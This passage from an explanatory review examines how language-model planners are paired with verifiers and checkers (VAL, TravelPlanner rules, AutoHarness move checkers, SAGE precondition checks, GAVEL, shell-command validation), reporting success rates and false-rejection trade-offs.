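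Anyone who has a domain model good enough to check plans can also give it to a classical planner, which did far better in this test. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that when a planner can solve a problem, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a language model in a loop. But they reply that a planner accepts only requests that fit its input language, and many real requests don't. In space missions, for instance, several specialists each examine a plan and confirm that they have no objection from their own point of view. Combining checks like these is easier than building one planner that covers them all.

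The household test included requests of this kind, such as heating a potato before mashing it, or taking a fork first and a knife last. The generated model had no predicates for such an order, so the goals given to Fast Downward could not include it. GPT-4 read the instructions in English, and Guan and colleagues found that all of its plans followed the requested order, although not all were executable. Fast Downward's plans also occasionally included odd actions, such as putting a knife on a toaster, which were rare in GPT-4's plans.

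But VAL can't check the order either. If GPT-4 had taken the knife before the fork, VAL would still have accepted the plan as long as the cutlery ended up on the table. The user would have to trust GPT-4 to get the order right, even though VAL had checked the rest of the plan. Both the planner and VAL could enforce the order if the model were extended, for example with a fact fork-taken that is a precondition for picking up anything else, but this takes extra work.

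A comparison by Wang and colleagues seems to give only limited support for keeping the language model as planner. On 500 household instructions, each with several tasks, their system GAVEL completed 92.6% with Qwen3-8B. A simple planner that works out its actions from the differences between the current scene and the desired one completed 60.2%. It failed on exactly those instructions that require an appliance, such as washing a plate, because the difference between two scenes doesn't show that the dishwasher has to run. GAVEL's action rules include the effects of appliances, so a classical planner searching through those rules might well have found the missing step.

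A better argument for checking is that a classical planner searches for any route to the goal that the domain model allows, including routes that exist only because of a mistake in the model. A language model that plans from its own knowledge may never try those routes. The 2023 test could not show this difference because experts had corrected its domain model. The ring tasks of Laule and colleagues fit the pattern, since DeepSeek's direct plans worked far more often than the unreviewed plans that a classical planner found using DeepSeek's domain models.

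Planning with a domain model makes sense when the model is trustworthy and can express the whole request. If the model is doubtful or incomplete, it may be safer to have a language model propose the plan and use the domain model only to check it.

### Checkers for travel plans

Travel plans are well suited to checking because adding up the cost of a trip is much easier than describing everything about travel as actions with preconditions and effects. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on TravelPlanner, a benchmark whose plans must stay within a budget, use only the flights, rooms and restaurants in the supplied data, and follow common-sense rules such as including a variety of restaurants. With up to ten rounds, GPT-4-Turbo fulfilled 20.6% of 180 requests, up from 4.4%.

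Gundawar and colleagues took the checkers behind these figures from the benchmark's own evaluation code instead of having a language model write them. The same rules checked the plans during the loop and scored them at the end, so a plan that passed every check was by definition a success. The improvement shows how well GPT-4-Turbo could use correct feedback, but not how good generated checkers are.

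Separately, the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the checkers. It wrote eight, covering room type, cuisine, budget, transport, missing information, variety of restaurants, variety of attractions, and whether the itinerary matched the data. For the budget checker, they described the plan's format and the available data tables in the prompt, then asked for a function that calculates the total cost for the whole party. They compared the generated code with the benchmark's code and report that it usually needed only minor changes, for instance to syntax or function calls, to match.

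These results are encouraging, but they don't include false acceptance or false rejection rates for the generated checkers. A program can also run without errors and still apply the wrong rule. For example, a budget checker that charged every traveller for a whole room would reject trips that a family sharing one room could afford.

The same experiment shows what happens when some requirements have no checker. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the planner, Gundawar and colleagues ran the loop with different sets of checks:

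| Checks in the loop | Plans that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Format only | 1.1% |
| Hard constraints only, such as the budget | 1.6% |
| Common-sense rules only | 2.8% |
| All of these | 5.0% |

Five percent is only nine plans, so the exact differences mean little. The order is still what one would expect, because a plan can satisfy half the rules and break the other half. Like a domain model with a missing precondition, a set of checkers with a missing rule can accept invalid plans.

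A larger follow-up, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, added three scheduling tasks and newer language models. It again used the benchmarks' code as checkers, with up to ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with checks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
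| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends across a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The abstract describes every output of such a system as "guaranteed correct". The introduction makes the more careful claim that every solution "is deemed correct by the critics". The calendar task shows why the second wording is better. The benchmark's original code accepted only one meeting time per problem, even when several were correct, and the researchers had to change it before use so that it stopped rejecting valid answers. People had written that code, so false rejections are not limited to generated checkers.

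The researchers varied the feedback in some experiments. On calendar tasks with GPT-4o-mini, reporting only the first error worked about as well as reporting all of them, while a message that said only that the time didn't work was less useful. In TravelPlanner, deleting rooms from the prompt once they had failed a check raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%. Deleting rooms prevents the language model from choosing the same unsuitable room twice, but it also makes the checker's mistakes permanent. If a generated checker wrongly rejects the only affordable room, the language model can't choose it later.

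### Learning the rules of games from illegal moves

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the checker, and nobody corrected the code. They start from a chess competition in which 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. They had the same model write Python code that recognises legal moves in 145 text-based games, and they removed any lists of available moves from the games' output so the code could not copy them.

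The code has two functions. One proposes a move, and the other takes the current board and a move and returns whether the move is legal. The system improves them as follows:

1. The code plays in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 moves. Play stops at an illegal move or a crash.
2. The system collects up to five failed moves, with their error messages.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites the code in response. If the checker had approved an illegal move, it revises both functions. If the checker had correctly rejected the move, it revises only the function that proposed it.
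4. The system keeps several versions of the code and chooses which one to revise next, favouring those that have done well while still trying others.

Training ends when all the moves are legal or time runs out. It took an average of 14.5 revisions across the 32 games that the researchers later used to compare players, though chess took 64. They then tested the code in ten new runs of each game, using the game's own rules as ground truth, and found no illegal moves in any of the 145 games.

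This result mainly shows that the code avoids accepting illegal moves. The score is the share of moves played that were legal, so code that accepted only a few legal moves and rejected all others would also score 100%. The 145 games also include many variants, such as nine versions of the number puzzle 2048.

The researchers also let the language model choose the moves. If the checker rejected a move, the model received a warning and tried again. Some illegal moves still got through in seven of 16 one-player games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, for example, 96.6% of moves were legal. Lou and colleagues don't explain why the checker did worse here than in its test on moves proposed by the code, where its result was perfect. The language model may have tried kinds of moves that the code never proposed during training, which would have left the checker's mistakes about them undetected.

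The checker still made a large difference. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a checker, it won 64.8%. But a legal move need not be a good one, as some of the one-player games show. The reward here runs from 0 to 1:

| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone | Legal moves, with checker | Reward, Flash alone | Reward, with checker |
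|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.21 |

In Peg Jump, where illegal moves had been a large part of the problem, the reward more than doubled. In the Fifteen Puzzle, most of the difficulty lies in choosing among legal moves. GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting made no illegal moves there and still earned a reward of only 0.18. In Bandit, where the player has to find out which option pays best, almost every move was legal from the start, so the checker could help little. The fall in reward in Bandit may be due to chance, since each system played each game only 20 times.

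The generated code also covers less than a domain model does. It checks one move against the real current board, and the game then supplies the next board. To check a complete plan in advance, a program must also predict the effect of every move, and it needs a definition of the goal.

### Household robots with written and learned rules

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a household-robot planner whose checker does track the effects of actions. Before each action, about 250 lines of Python compare the action's preconditions with a small symbolic state: where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and where things are. If a precondition is unmet, the language model rewrites the rest of the current sub-goal and leaves the others alone. Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds.

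Bui and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, and the main results come from the handwritten version. Across four language models and 38 tasks, the check blocked 206 actions. The rules determine what counts as a violation, so that number alone does not show that the blocked actions were wrong. Better evidence comes from AI2-THOR, the simulator that executed the plans. For a planner that writes its plan in one go, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. Three planners with more elaborate methods had gains of between 1.6 and 8.1 points, none of them statistically significant.

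The researchers also tested plans with and without the checker in VirtualHome, a separate benchmark with its own scoring rules. With the checker, executability rose by about 3.6 points for the two smaller language models but fell by 1.5 points for the largest. The drop is small, but a drop would be expected if a better planner makes fewer real errors for the checker to catch, while the checker still makes occasional mistakes. The share of plans that achieved the goal did not change for any model. There was little reason to expect a change, because the checker's rules deal with preconditions.

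The evidence on generated rules is a smaller, separate part of the work. A program looked at records of states, actions and whether each action had succeeded, and derived a list of preconditions for each action without any handwritten rules. The results were:

| Environment | Result |
|---|---|
| iTHOR, the original set of rooms | 14 of 16 handwritten rules recovered |
| ProcTHOR, automatically generated houses | 13 of 16 recovered |
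| ALFWorld, a text-based household game | 0.89 on held-out data |

In the first two environments, the learned rules were compared with handwritten ones, which are a reasonable reference but could contain mistakes. Bui and colleagues also report that the check worked about as well with the learned rules as with the handwritten ones, and that deleting rules at random made it worse only gradually. The two or three rules that the program failed to recover may not have mattered much in those tasks, but if a task depended on one of them, the check would miss violations of it. The ALFWorld result covers only the rules, because the planner's vocabulary did not yet include that game's actions for cleaning, heating and cooling.

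In GAVEL, the action rules are fixed in advance and trained models generate the description of each task. Wang and colleagues use two small add-ons to a language model. One extracts the objects and their stated locations from an instruction, and the other extracts the goal. Another network estimates which room an unseen object is in. Nobody corrects these outputs before planning starts. A simplified simulator scored the finished plans, and it agreed with the full simulator on all 100 single tasks that the researchers ran in both.

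When the action rules were reliable, most of the remaining errors came from the generated part. In one run on the 500 instructions, GAVEL failed 38 times. Of these failures, 21 came from extracting the wrong objects, nine from unmet goals, and five from plans that could not be executed. A plan can pass every check and still fail if the task description leaves out something the user mentioned.

GAVEL's results also suggest how much a good set of rules can add to a strong language model. On 100 of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 38.6% to 99.4%. Part of such gains comes from GAVEL's automatic repairs. On the 100 single tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 91.8% of the time with both repairs and error reports, 76.4% with error reports alone, and 76.2% with repairs alone. A system with generated action rules would do as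 well only if those rules were nearly as accurate as GAVEL's fixed rules.

### Shell commands checked against their help text

Software agents often act by typing commands into a shell, the text interface of an operating system. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describes a program that checks such commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. These figures combine three checks, and only one of them relies on a generated description of the tools:

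| Check | Source of the rule | Invalid commands of that type caught | Valid commands wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the syntax correct? | The shell's own parser | 100% | 0 of 1,986 |
| Does the program exist? | A search of the computer | 100% | 0 of 1,986 |
| Does the program have this option? | Help text and manual pages | 91.6% | 198 of 1,986 |

For the third check, a parser extracts each program's options from its documentation without using a language model, and nobody corrects the resulting list. All 198 false rejections came from real options that the parser had missed. In one of Althoubi's examples, an agent runs the search program `grep` with the option `--colour`. The British spelling is valid, but the parser may have recorded only the American one, in which case a strict check would reject the command.

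When the parser finds no options for a program, the check accepts the command. Althoubi also tried withholding judgement on options in which several letters follow a single dash, because they are ambiguous. That lowered the false-rejection rate from 10.0% to 7.0%. The number of missed invalid commands could not have risen, because none of the invalid commands in the test contained such an option.

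The valid commands came from a collection of human-written examples. Althoubi made the invalid ones by altering valid commands, and used the shell and the operating system to confirm the syntax errors and missing programs. The reference for invalid options was again a list extracted from help text and manual pages. If the documentation or the parser omitted a real option, the test could have counted a valid command as invalid. The 91.6% result is therefore less independent than the results for the other two checks.

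The test also contained four invalid commands for every valid one, and a competent agent's mistakes are probably much rarer. If 95% of an agent's commands were valid, then out of 1,000 commands the checker would catch 48 of the 50 invalid ones but also reject 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real language model, and all of them were valid, so it is unknown how often the checker catches real agents' errors. The paper suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program and issuing a warning about a suspicious option, which seems sensible given these error rates.

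None of the three checks examines what a command does, so a command that deletes the wrong folder passes if the program exists and the options are spelled correctly.

### Three plans that failed the check

In the household test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4 had to plan how to put a fork, a spoon and a knife on the dining table, in that order. Its 20-step plan had the order right, but at step 10 the robot took the spoon out of a lunch box in the fridge. The prompt had stated that the lunch box was shut, and the plan had not opened it. GPT-4's next note began "I have the spoon_1", and the plan continued to the table. VAL checked the plan against the model that GPT-4 had written and experts had corrected, and stopped at step 10.

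The error message listed three unmet conditions: the fridge has a flat surface to work on, the lunch box "cannot be opened", and the lunch box is open. The last two look contradictory, probably because they come from a single rule that a container must either have no lid or be open, and the translation into English dropped the "or". To repair the plan, GPT-4 had to work out that the robot should carry the lunch box to a counter and open it there.

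The main example in *SAGE* resembles the milk problem. A language model's plan has the robot pick up a potato from a fridge that is still closed, and nothing in the plan marks the step as doubtful. Bui and colleagues' handwritten rules flag the action before the simulator executes it, and the language model then rewrites only the steps for that sub-goal.

The third plan is for the three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, on a budget of $1,400. GPT-4o-mini returned a complete itinerary with flight numbers, restaurants and a place to stay. Gundawar and colleagues ran checkers that applied the benchmark's own rules and found two errors. The booking did not meet the room's minimum stay, and the breakfast on the third day was invalid or missing from the supplied data. The checkers did not flag the room's name, "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute, Myrtle Beach",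 although Pratt Institute is in New York.
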